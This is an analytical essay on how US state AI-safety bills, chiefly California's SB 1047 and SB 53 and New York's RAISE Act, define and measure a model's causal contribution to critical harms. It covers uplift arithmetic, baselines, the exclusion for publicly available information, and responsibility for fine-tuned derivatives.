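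The choice of actor can matter more than any of this. An answer that greatly improves an amateur's chances of success may barely help a professional chemist. New York's draft referred to "the actor", so a court would have considered what the attacker already knew. California's draft did not say for whom the harm had to be more difficult to cause without the model, so a developer could have reached different conclusions about the same model depending on whether it tested the model with amateurs, experts or both.

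The two drafts also differed on which version of the model to compare. California's draft counted a capability even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. It therefore compared having no covered model with having this one after experts had brought out its most dangerous abilities.

### The arithmetic of uplift

Probability is easier to handle than difficulty. Let p0 be an attacker's chance of success without the model and p1 the chance with it. There are at least three ways to express the uplift:

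- The **difference**, p1 − p0, is the added risk per attempt.
- The **ratio**, p1 / p0, is how many times likelier success becomes.
- The **probability of causation**, (p1 − p0) / p1, is the share of successful attacks with the model that would have failed without it.

The last of these depends on some assumptions, but a count of attacks illustrates it. Suppose 100 similar groups attempt an attack and the model raises their chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. Three attacks succeed, one of which would have succeeded anyway, so the model made the difference in two out of three. If the model instead raises the chance from 60 percent to 90 percent, 90 attacks succeed, 60 of which would have succeeded anyway, so the model made the difference in 30 out of 90, or one in three.

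| Measure | From 1% to 3% | From 60% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 points | 30 points |
| Ratio | 3 | 1.5 |
| Probability of causation | 67% | 33% |
| Extra successes per 100 attempts | 2 | 30 |

The second model produces fifteen times as many extra attacks as the first, but the first model's developer is more likely to lose a lawsuit over any single attack.

In civil cases, a claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, which *Causality and Association* (2007) describes as the "51% rule". If a model exactly doubles the number of successful attacks, half of them would have happened without it, so the chance that any one attack depended on the model is 50 percent. The probability of causation is 1 − 1/ratio, where the ratio is the risk with the model divided by the risk without it. This probability exceeds one half only when the model more than doubles the risk.

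Courts have used this rule for diseases. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a 2004 case in which a federal court in California required a doubling of the risk to prove that a woman's breast implants had caused her cancer. The same arithmetic is also used in road-accident cases. In an example from *Principles and Methods for Evidence-Based Quantification of the Effect of Seat Belt*, the risk of injury is 15 percent without a seat belt and 10 percent with one. The ratio is 1.5 and the probability of causation is 33 percent, as in the 60-to-90 example, but the difference is 5 points instead of 30. The probability of causation depends only on the ratio, so it doesn't show whether the added risk is small or large.

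"Substantially more likely" could refer to either the ratio of the two probabilities or the difference between them. The first developer's lawyer would say that its model added only two percentage points, and the second developer's lawyer would say that its model less than doubled the risk. Comparing odds would favor the first developer, because the odds roughly triple in the first example, from 1:99 to 3:97, and rise sixfold in the second, from 60:40 to 90:10.

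The measures conflict more sharply when the attackers differ in skill. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 for each of a thousand amateurs, and from 60 percent to 90 percent for each of five expert groups. The ratio is 100 for the amateurs and 1.5 for the experts. But if they all try, the model adds, on average, about one successful attack by amateurs and 1.5 by experts. A developer that looked only for large ratios would focus on the amateurs and miss the larger part of the added harm.

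### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if attackers who use the model are otherwise similar to those who don't. But groups that seek out a frontier model may be more determined, and so more likely to succeed even without it, or less skilled, and so more in need of help. Either difference would distort a comparison of success rates. A controlled trial avoids this by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model.

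The attackers in the case must also be typical of the population that the figures describe. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, says that the statistical estimate has to be weighed with the other evidence and does not override it. If the nerve-agent group's messages showed that it had failed at the same step for three weeks and was about to give up, a court would learn far more about that group from them than from an average over a hundred others.

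The remaining assumption, which statisticians call *monotonicity*, is that any group that would succeed without the model would also succeed with it. This may be false, since a group could trust a wrong answer from the model, or the developer could notice the group's questions and call the police. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) points out that data can refute monotonicity, if the success rate is lower with the model, but usually cannot confirm it.

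Without monotonicity, the formula gives only a minimum. Suppose that, among the 100 groups whose chance rises from 60 to 90 percent, the model misleads ten that would otherwise have succeeded. Ninety still succeed with the model, but only 50 of those would have succeeded without it, so the model made the difference for the other 40, or 44 percent of the 90. That is the maximum for these figures, because only 40 groups would have failed without the model.

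Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives the general limits. When the two sets of attackers are comparable, the probability of causation is at least (p1 − p0) / p1, or zero if that is negative, and at most min(p1, 1 − p0) / p1. The range is 67 to 100 percent for the rise from 1 to 3 percent, and 33 to 44 percent for the rise from 60 to 90 percent. So the probability for the second developer is below one half whether or not monotonicity holds, unless there is more specific evidence about the attackers.

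A low ratio is less conclusive when success is rare. If the model raises the chance of success from 2 to 3 percent, the ratio is again 1.5, but the probability that a given success required the model is between 33 and 100 percent. This is why *Epidemiological evidence in law* concludes that a ratio below 2 does not by itself disprove causation, and why Tian and Pearl call the doubling rule conservative.

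These figures are estimates, and rare events are hard to estimate. *Causality and Association* mentions a stricter proposal, under which the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio must be above 2. Suppose 1,000 attempts without a model yield 10 successes and 1,000 attempts with it yield 30. The estimated ratio is 3, but the interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.1, so the result would fail that test even with 2,000 attempts.

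A probability of success also needs a time limit, because the probability of causation depends on the period chosen. If a group has a 10 percent chance of success each year without a model and a 30 percent chance with it, the ratio over the first year is 3 and the probability of causation is 67 percent. Over ten years, the same group's chance is about 65 percent without the model and 97 percent with it, so the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability of causation to 33 percent.

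The fall occurs because the formula treats a group that succeeds in year two, but would otherwise have succeeded in year eight, as unaffected by the model. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, which is mainly about disease, says that courts also count an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later. It warns that people often confuse the excess share of cases with the probability of causation. For an attack, a six-year delay might matter a great deal because it would give the police more time to find the group.

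### Which models to remove from the comparison

Everything in the formulas depends on p0, which depends on the *baseline*, meaning what attackers could still use in the "without the model" case.

The April text of SB 1047 used a baseline of having no access to "a covered model", rather than no access to the particular model in question. The natural reading is that this baseline excluded every covered model. Suppose three companies each had a covered model that could give a group the missing step in making a nerve agent. None of the companies could argue that the group would have used a competitor's model instead, because the baseline excluded those models too. It still included textbooks, search engines and smaller AI models.

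This baseline was also fairly stable. At that stage, a model counted as covered if its training had used more than 10^26 operations, or if it could be expected to perform about as well as a model trained on that much computing power in 2024. The baseline therefore excluded any model that met the second standard, however little it cost to train. The tools left in the baseline could improve only to roughly the level of the best models of 2024.

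The comparison could overstate a model's contribution to an attack. Suppose that in 2030 nearly every office used covered models for translation, purchasing and bookkeeping. A criminal group would find almost everything harder without them, including an attack, even if the model it used could not provide any useful information about chemistry.

The amendment of 5 June 2024 narrowed the comparison in California's SB 1047. The new baseline left out only those covered models that did not have a "limited duty exemption". The exemption was for models without a hazardous capability, and these models therefore stayed in the baseline. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, credits Charles Foster with noticing this effect and welcomes it, because the old baseline could have led to absurd comparisons. Under the amended wording, a newer model's help with a group's bookkeeping no longer counted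 against it if an exempt model could do the work equally well.

But the new definition was circular. A model was exempt if it had no hazardous capability, and whether it had one depended on which models were exempt. Suppose only one model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. If that model is exempt, it stays in the baseline, so the attack is no harder in the baseline and the model qualifies for its exemption. If it is not exempt, the baseline excludes it, the attack becomes much harder, and the model does not qualify. Both answers are consistent with the text. A court would presumably have started with models that were safe on other grounds and then assessed riskier ones, although the text did not require this.

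Working upwards from one exempt model to the next has its own problem, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose "significantly more difficult" means that the model at least doubles an attacker's chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 20 percent over the best exempt one. Each is below the limit, becomes exempt and joins the baseline for the next. After ten models, the attacker's chance has risen from 1 percent to 6.2 percent, and no model has exceeded the limit. The bill did require a reasonable margin for safety and assurance that a model would not "come close" to a hazardous capability. These requirements would have slowed the increase but might not have stopped it.

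The same amendment also let the rest of the baseline improve. It removed the clause about equivalent performance and limited covered models to those that cost more than $100 million to train. As thezvi notes, models outside the definition would then become stronger as computing became cheaper and training methods improved. The amendment therefore made it easier in two ways for a developer to show that its model added little.

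The new baseline lasted about two weeks, until the California Assembly's privacy committee dropped the hazardous-capability test. Later versions of the bill had no explicit comparison of this kind.

### When any one of several models would be enough

New York's A print used a different baseline. The test was whether the developer's own "activities" had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, so the comparison was with a world that lacked that developer's activities but still had its competitors' models.

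This matters most when a harm is *overdetermined*, meaning that it had several causes and any one of them would have been enough. Suppose a group has a 2 percent chance of making a nerve agent without a frontier model and a 20 percent chance with any one of three equally good models. If the first company had never released its model, the group would have used one of the other two and still had a 20 percent chance, so the first company's uplift is zero. The same is true of the second and third companies. But if none of the three models had been released, the chance would have been 2 percent, which gives a ratio of 10 and a probability of causation of 90 percent for the three together.

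Models are rarely perfect substitutes. Suppose two companies offer models, and one model has stricter filters. The group's chance of causing the harm is 20 percent if it can use the model with looser filters, 12 percent if it can use only the stricter one, and 2 percent if it can use neither.

| Model removed | Chance without it | Chance with both available | Difference | Probability of causation |
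|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lax company's | 12% | 20% | 8 points | 40% |
| The strict company's | 20% | 20% | None | 0% |
| Both | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 90% |

The two models together add 18 points of risk, but removing them one at a time accounts for only 8. Neither company is held responsible for the other 10. The lax company contributed to the risk, but not enough to meet a more-likely-than-not test.

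The incentives this wording creates are worse than the totals. If the strict company loosens its filters to match its competitor's, each model becomes a perfect replacement for the other, and the uplift from each falls to zero. Loosening the filters doesn't make the strict company more liable, and it gives the lax company a complete defense. Similarly, a company that releases a dangerous model in January, when nobody else has one, could escape liability for an attack in June if two competitors have caught up by then.

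Two features of the A print might have limited this defense. In ordinary speech, someone who lends a burglar a ladder has made the burglary easier, even if a neighbor would have lent him another one. A court could have read "made it substantially easier" in that everyday sense and ignored the alternatives. The print also counted the *creation* of the model among the developer's activities. If a competitor had trained its own model on the first model's outputs, that model would not have existed without the first one.

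Legal theorists have a more general answer to overdetermined harm. On one well-known account, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The group's intent, equipment and textbook were enough for the attack when combined with the answer from the first company's model, but not without it. The first company's model was therefore a cause, even though a second company's model was available. If the group never used the second model, that model was not a cause, because it was not part of what happened.

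This gives sensible results after an attack, when investigators know which model the group used. It is less helpful before release, when the developer has to estimate a risk without knowing what any future attackers will use, and so has to choose a baseline.

### Is marginal risk the right measure?

Marginal risk is the risk that one more model adds, given everything attackers can already use. A baseline that removes only the developer's own model measures exactly this.

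The argument for considering marginal risk is that it shows what a decision about a model would change. If a new model gives attackers nothing that three others don't already give them, keeping it off the market prevents no attacks and denies ordinary users its benefits. The comparison also protects general-purpose tools. Attackers use email and spreadsheets, but few people would say the makers of that software should be held responsible for a bombing, because the attackers could easily have managed some other way. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that helps with routine work.

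Critics can reply that this comparison suits a single company but not a legislature, because a law binds every developer it covers at once. Legislators are choosing between a world in which all those developers must hold back dangerous models and one in which none must. In the example with three equal models, those two worlds differ by 18 percentage points. If each company could defend its release by pointing to the other two, all three releases would be lawful, and the rule would prevent nothing even if perfectly enforced.

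That reply is convincing only for models within the law's reach. California cannot recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded, and it may have little power over a developer that does no business in the state. The April text removed all covered models from the baseline, including those California could not have kept from an attacker. A better rule would remove only the models that the law could have kept from an attacker. Neither draft did this, and such a rule would have been harder to apply, since a court would have to decide how many foreign or already released models a group could realistically have used.

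A second objection to marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one, as in the chain of ten models. A fixed baseline avoids this because developers compare every new model with the tools of a single year, such as 2024. However, the comparison becomes outdated. By 2035, a model weaker than the software on an ordinary phone might look hazardous next to the tools of 2024, even though withholding it would protect nobody. Legislators could update the baseline every few years, but the increases before each update would then no longer count.

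Critics also point to harms that are already likely. Once an attacker's chance of success without the model reaches 50 percent, no model can more than double it. If we also assume monotonicity, meaning that the model never prevents an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, then no developer could be found more likely than not to have caused the harm. Developers would have the most freedom when the world was already in the most danger. This problem comes from using a ratio, but marginal risk can also be measured as a difference. If a model raises the chance of success from 60 to 90 percent, a regulator deciding whether to allow its release can count the 30-point increase as a very large marginal risk.

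Much of the disagreement comes from using one comparison for two purposes. An official deciding after an attack whether to penalise a company can fairly ask what that company's own conduct changed. This test needs an exception for overdetermined harm, where the conduct of any one of several companies would have been enough to cause the harm, because otherwise they could all escape penalties by blaming one another. For a law that sets the conditions for releasing a model, it makes more sense to measure the combined effect of the models the law governs.

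New York's A print used the company-by-company comparison both for harm that had already happened and for the ban on deployment, because its definition of critical harm applied to both. The ban applied only if deploying the model "would create an unreasonable risk". A company preparing a release could therefore have argued that its competitors were about to release equally dangerous models, and each competitor could have made the same argument.

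## Harm from information that is already public

When the California Assembly's privacy committee removed SB 1047's hazardous-capability test in June 2024, it kept one part of the old comparison by excluding from "critical harm" any harm that came from information people could already get elsewhere. The three enacted laws word their exclusion differently, and the original RAISE Act and SB 3444 have none.

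The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection limited the exclusion to information because the full comparison would have excluded too many harms. Its *SB 1047* (2024) gives the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The bill's author and sponsors had meant to exclude only information that a model could provide but that people could easily find online or elsewhere. The committee's replacement therefore excluded only harm from information that a model outputs, provided that the information was "otherwise publicly accessible".

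The committee called its own solution imperfect. It thought advanced AI would in effect gain some of the protection of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The text also did not address the possibility that information found online had come from another advanced AI. Senator Wiener promised to keep refining the wording. By the end of August, the clause specified who had to be able to get the information, and covered models no longer counted as an alternative source.

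### Accessible to whom, in what form, from which sources

| | SB 1047, June 2024 amendments | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause removes | Harm caused or enabled by the information | Harm caused or materially enabled by the information | A foreseeable and material risk from the information |
| Who must have access | The public | "An ordinary person", who must "reasonably" have it | The public |
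| Form of the public version | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Substantially similar" |
| Sources that do not count | None | Covered models and their derivatives | All foundation models |

Legislators added the exclusion for public information to SB 53 late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, repeats California's clause word for word, and the Illinois General Assembly also used it in SB 315.

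Summaries of the clause can mislead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) correctly calls the California and New York definitions identical, but it shortens the ending to "another source", which could lead readers to think that a competitor's chatbot counts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) keeps the requirement that the source be something other than a foundation model.

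SB 1047 measured access by what an ordinary person could reasonably get. A library book or a web page that turns up in a simple search would qualify, but a document held by a few specialist laboratories would not. A paper that anyone can download but only a trained chemist can follow is harder to classify. "Accessible" most naturally means that a person can get the paper, but a court could have decided that information is not accessible to people who can't understand it.

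Under the enacted laws, the test is whether the public version of the information is in a "substantially similar form" to the model's answer. These laws do not mention the ordinary person or reasonableness, so a specialist paper counts as public even if few people can follow it. But if a model turns the chemist's paper into instructions for a beginner, those instructions may not be public. SB 1047 would have dealt with this gap between expert and beginner by considering the reader rather than comparing the two texts.

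Comparing texts is easier in practice, because a developer can put the model's answer next to a page from a book. But none of the laws defines "form", which could mean the wording, the level of detail or the order of the steps. The clause exists to exclude risks that the model does not add, so the most sensible test is whether somebody could do about as much with the public version as with the model's answer. The result again depends on the reader, since a beginner may gain a great deal from a summary that adds nothing for a chemist.

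The versions differ most in which sources they rule out. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models and their derivatives. A model that cost $90 million to train was not covered, so if an ordinary person could get the missing step from that model, harm caused by a covered model supplying the same step would have been excluded. Like the baseline in the 5 June draft, the exclusion would have widened as training became cheaper. A developer might also have widened it deliberately by training a small new model on a covered model's answers. A derivative had to be a copy of a covered model, so the new model would probably have counted as an independent source.

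Under the enacted laws, no foundation model counts as a source. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The definition sets no minimum size or cost, so it includes a small chatbot that runs on a phone. It probably doesn't include a program trained only on chemical data to predict reactions, so that program's published results could still count. The pages a search engine links to can also count, but an AI-written summary shown above the links doesn't.

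A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. It can still point to that chatbot to dispute the causal link if the court chooses a baseline that includes competitors' models.

None of the clauses specifies who has to prove that the information was public. Courts usually put that burden on the party relying on an exception. That makes sense here because the developer would only have to find one suitable page, whereas the state would have to show that no such page existed.

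### Six hard cases

The group making a nerve agent might have got its missing step from a model in several ways. The table gives the most likely result for each, assuming that the model's answer is the only help in dispute.

| What the model did | SB 1047 | Enacted laws |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a passage from a textbook | Excluded | Excluded |
| Combined twelve papers into one plan | Unclear | Probably not excluded |
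| Translated a foreign manual | Probably excluded | Unclear |
| Worked out why the group's own attempt had failed | Probably not excluded | Not excluded |
| Repeated an article that costs $40 | Probably excluded | Probably excluded |
| Repeated a web page that an AI had written | Unclear | Unclear |

**The textbook passage** is the case the drafters had in mind, and the exclusion covers it without anyone having to determine what caused the harm. The original RAISE Act, archived in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), had no such exclusion, so the developer would have had to dispute the causal link and might have lost if the group had never heard of the book.

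The difference between the two wordings is clearest when a model combines published papers. Suppose twelve papers each cover one part of the work, and two of them contradict each other. The model picks the twelve from thousands, decides which of the two is right and puts everything in order. Under SB 1047, the developer would say that an ordinary person could download every paper, and that the bill's plural "sources" allowed for information spread over several places. The state would reply that the useful information was the selection and the judgment about the contradiction, which no paper contained. The word "reasonably" would have helped the state, because few ordinary people could find the right twelve papers in a reasonable time.

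The state has a better argument under the enacted laws, because twelve papers are not in substantially the same form as one finished plan, even if every fact in the plan is public. The laws also refer to "a source" in the singular, but this may not matter much because a general rule of interpretation lets the singular include the plural.

**Translation** changes the language but little else. An ordinary Californian who can't read the manual could have put it through a free translation program, and under SB 1047 that program would count as a source as long as it was not a covered model. Under the enacted laws, the result depends on how "form" is read. The translation has the same facts, in the same order and at the same level of detail, which favors the developer. But a group that could not read the original could use the manual only because it was translated. The developer's case is stronger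 if good translation programs that are not foundation models are freely available, because the group could then have had nearly the same text without a foundation model.

**Troubleshooting** is probably the most important case, because a chatbot can do it and a book cannot. The group describes what it did and what went wrong, and the model identifies the mistake. A public guide might list the same mistake among twenty others, but the group needed to know which one it had made, and no public source could have told it that. The developer could still argue under SB 1047 that the guide made the information accessible. A general list is also not in a similar form to a diagnosis of one particular failure. So the railway attack, in which the model answered the group's questions over several weeks, would probably fall outside the exclusion under both wordings, even if every general principle the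 model relied on was in print.

A paywall does not make an article private if anybody can pay. Price matters more under SB 1047, which requires that the information be reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. A $40 article meets that requirement, but a database costing $30,000 a year does not. The enacted laws have no such requirement, so a developer could argue that the database is public too if the seller accepts any customer. If the seller screens customers and turns some away, the database is hard to call public under any of these texts.

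In June 2024, the committee noticed a problem with text first written by an AI, which the later wording only partly solved. Suppose somebody asks a frontier model for the missing step and posts the answer on a website. A year later, another company's model gives the same answer to the group. If the wording is read literally, the website is "a source other than a foundation model", so a single post would exclude the information for every developer from then on, and a developer could arrange for such a post. If the origin of the text matters instead, the exclusion is harder to abuse but also harder to apply, since nobody may be able to tell who or what wrote an anonymous page.

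A court would probably go by a page's origin if it was known, at least if the developer had arranged the post, and otherwise treat the page as an ordinary source. The problem will grow as models write more of the web. It is also worse under the enacted laws than it would have been under SB 1047, because they disqualify many more models and so put the status of far more online text in doubt. None of the bills or enacted laws sets a cutoff date, so a page posted after the model's release but before the attack might or might not count.

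### Who is the ordinary person?

Readers of *my takes on sb 1047*, a LessWrong post by a supporter of the bill, argued over the phrase "ordinary person". In the post's simple account of the exclusion, harm does not count if the model gives a terrorist the same advice as Google. Harm from a model that halved the cost of a weapon would probably not count either, the post adds, because a determined terrorist would pay double, but harm from a model that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would.

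A commenter objected that this was not what the bill said. The commenter wrote that the ordinary person in tort law knows little more than that ice makes roads slippery, and so would lack much basic computing knowledge. Developers could then be liable for repeating published material. One reply was that the bill referred to what an ordinary person could access, not what they knew, and that smaller models outside the bill already gave ordinary people access to nearly all existing information. On this reading, the bill seemed almost to require the covered model to have done original intellectual work.

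The reply is right about the text and was meant to reassure the bill's critics, but it describes a serious weakness for anyone who wanted a strict law. If nearly everything a small chatbot could explain counted as accessible, developers could have escaped responsibility for almost any help short of a new discovery. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a much narrower exclusion, with the example of "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". A lot of information is hard to find with a search engine, but a patient user could get it from a small model.

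The critic worried mainly about liability for competent scientific help. Suppose a gifted teacher posts videos on bioengineering. Students praise the teacher and start companies, and then one viewer uses the videos to make a weapon. Free-speech norms protect the teacher. If a model explained the subject equally well and one user made a weapon with its help, its developer could be liable. The critic saw no reason to treat the teacher and the developer differently.

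One commenter in the thread argued that a chatbot is more like a private tutor than a video. If a teacher had given personal lessons to someone who then built a weapon, the authorities would investigate the teacher. The commenter also doubted that any layperson had ever carried out a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack without experts helping with the hard parts. If so, published explanations have not been enough so far, which is a reason to treat personal help differently. But this was one person's impression, and the absence of such attacks may only mean that few laypeople have tried.

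The comparison with the teacher also overstates what the exclusion did. If the teacher's videos were public, the exclusion would have protected a model that repeated them. Even where the exclusion did not apply, the state still had to show that the model materially enabled the harm before a developer could be liable. Another reply gave the example of a model that explained technical terms an ordinary person could not follow. The exclusion might not apply, but the help would probably not be material if the attacker could cheaply have hired an unscrupulous expert to explain the terms.

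Still, the critic had identified a real drawback. A model is useful to scientists because it explains and applies things that most people could not work out from the literature. On the stricter reading of "accessible", the exclusion would not have covered much of that help, so a cautious developer might have restricted it. Another commenter argued that this created an odd incentive, because the safest way to keep models helping would be to first publish all the potentially dangerous science in language plain enough for any ordinary person to understand.

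The enacted wording reduces this concern when the user is a specialist. If a model gives a chemist an answer much like a published paper, the exclusion applies whether or not a non-specialist could understand it. The exclusion offers weaker protection when a model explains the paper to a beginner, which is also when it is most likely to give an attacker something new. Whether the exclusion applies also matters less because none of these laws bans releasing a model.

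### Information and acts

The exclusions cover information that a model "outputs" but do not mention actions that a model takes. This distinction mattered little for chatbots but matters more for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks themselves.

Suppose a security researcher publishes a way to break into the control systems of water utilities. A hacker asks a model to explain the method and then spends months using it. SB 1047's exclusion would apply if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the published method, and the enacted laws would not cover the attack anyway, because a human directed it. Suppose instead that an agent reads the researcher's publication and, without supervision, breaks into four hundred utilities over a weekend. The exclusion would not cover this attack just because the method was public, since the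 harm comes from the model's own conduct.

A developer would have a weak argument that the exclusion covers an agent's commands because they are text, even if the researcher's page contains the same command to open a valve. The damage comes from a computer carrying out the command, not from anyone learning it. If commands counted as information, developers could also use the exclusion for much of the autonomous conduct that the definitions expressly list. The California committee also narrowed the clause so that the bill would still cover a robot that did something any person could do. That history is only indirect evidence in New York and Illinois, but their legislatures adopted wording that descends from the same clause.

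No equivalent exclusion exists for acts that anyone could have performed. If an AI agent bought the nerve-agent group's equipment, rented a workshop and booked the deliveries, the developer could not rely on the public-information exclusion, even though the group could have done it all by phone without secret knowledge. Under the enacted laws, the developer could still argue that this was not the "expert-level assistance" they require. SB 1047 had no such requirement for weapons, so the developer would have had to argue that the agent's help was not material.

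As agents take on more of the work, they will increasingly add labor and speed instead of knowledge, so the exclusion for public information will apply to a smaller share of the risk. Developers will then have to rely more on disputing the causal link, and proving that an attack would have happened anyway is much harder than showing that information was already in a textbook.

Many attacks would involve both information and acts, and SB 1047 handled these badly because it excluded "harms" that public information had materially enabled. Suppose an agent gives the group a published method and then operates the laboratory equipment for them. The public information materially enabled the attack, so a literal reading would exclude the whole attack, including the agent's laboratory work. The same would be true if the model supplied one public step and one secret step. A court would probably have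 rejected this reading, since almost every attack depends on some public information. The enacted laws avoid the problem by excluding only the risk "from" the information, so the risk from the agent's laboratory work or from the secret step still counts.

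## Fine-tuned models and models combined with other software

If a model's weights are open, a group that wants help with a nerve agent can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, or connect it to other programs. Someone then has to decide whether the altered model still counts as the original developer's, and how much of the resulting harm came from the original model. SB 1047 had detailed rules on both points, and one of those rules appears to contain a drafting mistake.

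### Who answered for a modified model

In SB 1047's early drafts, the original developer was responsible for every modified version of a model, however much other people had changed it. The California Legislature's April 2024 text defined a derivative model as any modified or unmodified copy of a model, or any combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, people who built on someone else's model had no requirements to meet, and all of them fell on the original developer.

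That developer had to anticipate, among other things, capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March 2024 draft, it also had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release to stop anyone from using the model to create a derivative that then caused a critical harm, and to set reasonable requirements before release for people who developed derivatives.

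*Thoughts on SB 1047* criticised the bill for lacking a reasonable definition of when a derivative becomes a new model. If a company released a model trained with 10^26 operations and a rival trained it further with another 10^27, the company would still have been responsible for the result, even though the rival had done ten times as much training. The blogger thezvi called the lack of such a definition the bill's biggest problem, because anyone who released open weights could have become liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them.

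Legislators then changed the dividing line three times in three months.

| Text of SB 1047 | When a fine-tuned copy became a new model |
|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | Never |
| 5 June 2024 | Fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original computing power |
| June committee amendments | Fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations |
| Final text, August 2024 | Fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million |

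The 25 percent rule assigned responsibility by share of the work. If the fine-tuner had used less than a quarter of the original computing power, thezvi argued, the original developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences. Fine-tuners could not apply the rule without knowing how much computing power the original model had taken, so the 5 June text required developers to tell them.

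A fixed number is simpler, but it treats models of different sizes differently. 3×10^25 operations is 30 percent of the original training for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27. Somebody else would therefore have become responsible for a larger model after proportionally less fine-tuning.

The June amendments also closed a loophole. Derivative models had been exempt from most of the bill's requirements, and the definition did not require them to belong to someone other than the original developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a developer could copy its own model to different hardware and claim the exemption for the copy. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and covered model derivatives.

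The $10 million condition, added in August, was meant to protect people who fine-tune open models. Anyone who spent less was not a "developer" and had no obligations, Calvin explains, and no agency could lower the figure. A person also had to reach the threshold alone. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting a large run between them to avoid the rule. Those principles would not help if ten unconnected companies each spent $2 million improving the previous company's version. The final model would have received $20 million of fine-tuning, but none of the ten would be its developer.

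According to the final text from the California Legislature, some of the original developer's duties, including cybersecurity, the ability to shut a model down and the reporting of safety incidents, applied only to copies it controlled. Other duties covered derivatives no matter who held them, including copies that strangers had fine-tuned. The developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. It also had to take reasonable care to stop them from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to ensure that people could trace the derivatives' actions. It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

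The developer also could not pass this responsibility on through a licence, because the bill voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to another person in exchange for access to the developer's products.

Fine-tuning above both thresholds was supposed to move responsibility to the fine-tuner. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi, describes the resulting model as the fine-tuner's responsibility and no longer the original developer's. But while the bill's text makes the fine-tuner a developer with a full set of duties, no clause releases the company that trained the original model. That company's safety protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. If it had released weights that obviously needed only $11 million of further training to become very dangerous, the state could have argued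 that the original model materially enabled any harm that followed.

### The $10 million phrase

The final bill listed four kinds of covered model derivative: an unmodified copy, a copy with changes unrelated to fine-tuning, a fine-tuned copy, and a copy combined with other software. Section 22602(f)(3) defined a fine-tuned copy as one whose fine-tuning used computing power "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations and costing *more* than $10 million.

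On a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A cheaper fine-tune isn't a new covered model either, since that category has the same cost threshold.

| Computing power used in fine-tuning | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3×10^25 operations | Derivative | Neither |
| More than 3×10^25 operations | New covered model | Neither |

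The right-hand column contains almost every fine-tune, including small ones that could remove a model's safeguards. If the nerve-agent group spent $500 on fine-tuning, its model would belong in that column.

The literal reading also leaves very little in the derivative category. At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, $10 million buys 10^25, so the definition would cover only runs of between 10^25 and 3×10^25 operations. That range shrinks as computing gets cheaper. It disappears once 10^26 operations cost less than about $33 million, because any run of up to 3×10^25 then costs less than $10 million. Zvi presumed in 2024 that prices would fall that far by January 2027. If so, the definition would have covered nothing from then on, unless the state's Government Operations Agency raised the computing limit.

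Legislators probably did not intend this. The June committee text defined fine-tuned derivatives by computing power alone, and Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm's summary of the bill as it stood in July, mentions only the limit of 3×10^25 operations. The cost phrase therefore came in with the August amendments. Calvin's overview of those amendments presents the $10 million figure only as protection for small fine-tuners and gives no sign that anyone wanted to free the original developer from responsibility for cheap modifications.

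The most likely explanation is that a drafter inserted the same phrase into two neighbouring definitions. The phrase works as intended in the definition of a covered model, where it makes the test for a new model harder to meet. In the definition of a derivative, it should have been reversed, so that a fine-tune remained a derivative if it fell short of *either* threshold. Another sign of haste is that the bill adjusts the $10 million in the covered-model definition for inflation every year but not the $10 million in the derivative definition, so the two figures would have diverged.

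Most summaries of the final bill describe the rule that legislators seem to have meant. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from the sponsors' side, defines a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, without mentioning cost. The law firm Pillsbury also includes fine-tuned models without a cost limit, and Zvi says that fine-tunes below $10 million remain the original developer's responsibility. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, applies the $10 million figure to derivatives, but it also says that they must use *at least* 3×10^25 operations. That is the test for a new covered model, so the blog's summary is weak evidence for the literal reading.

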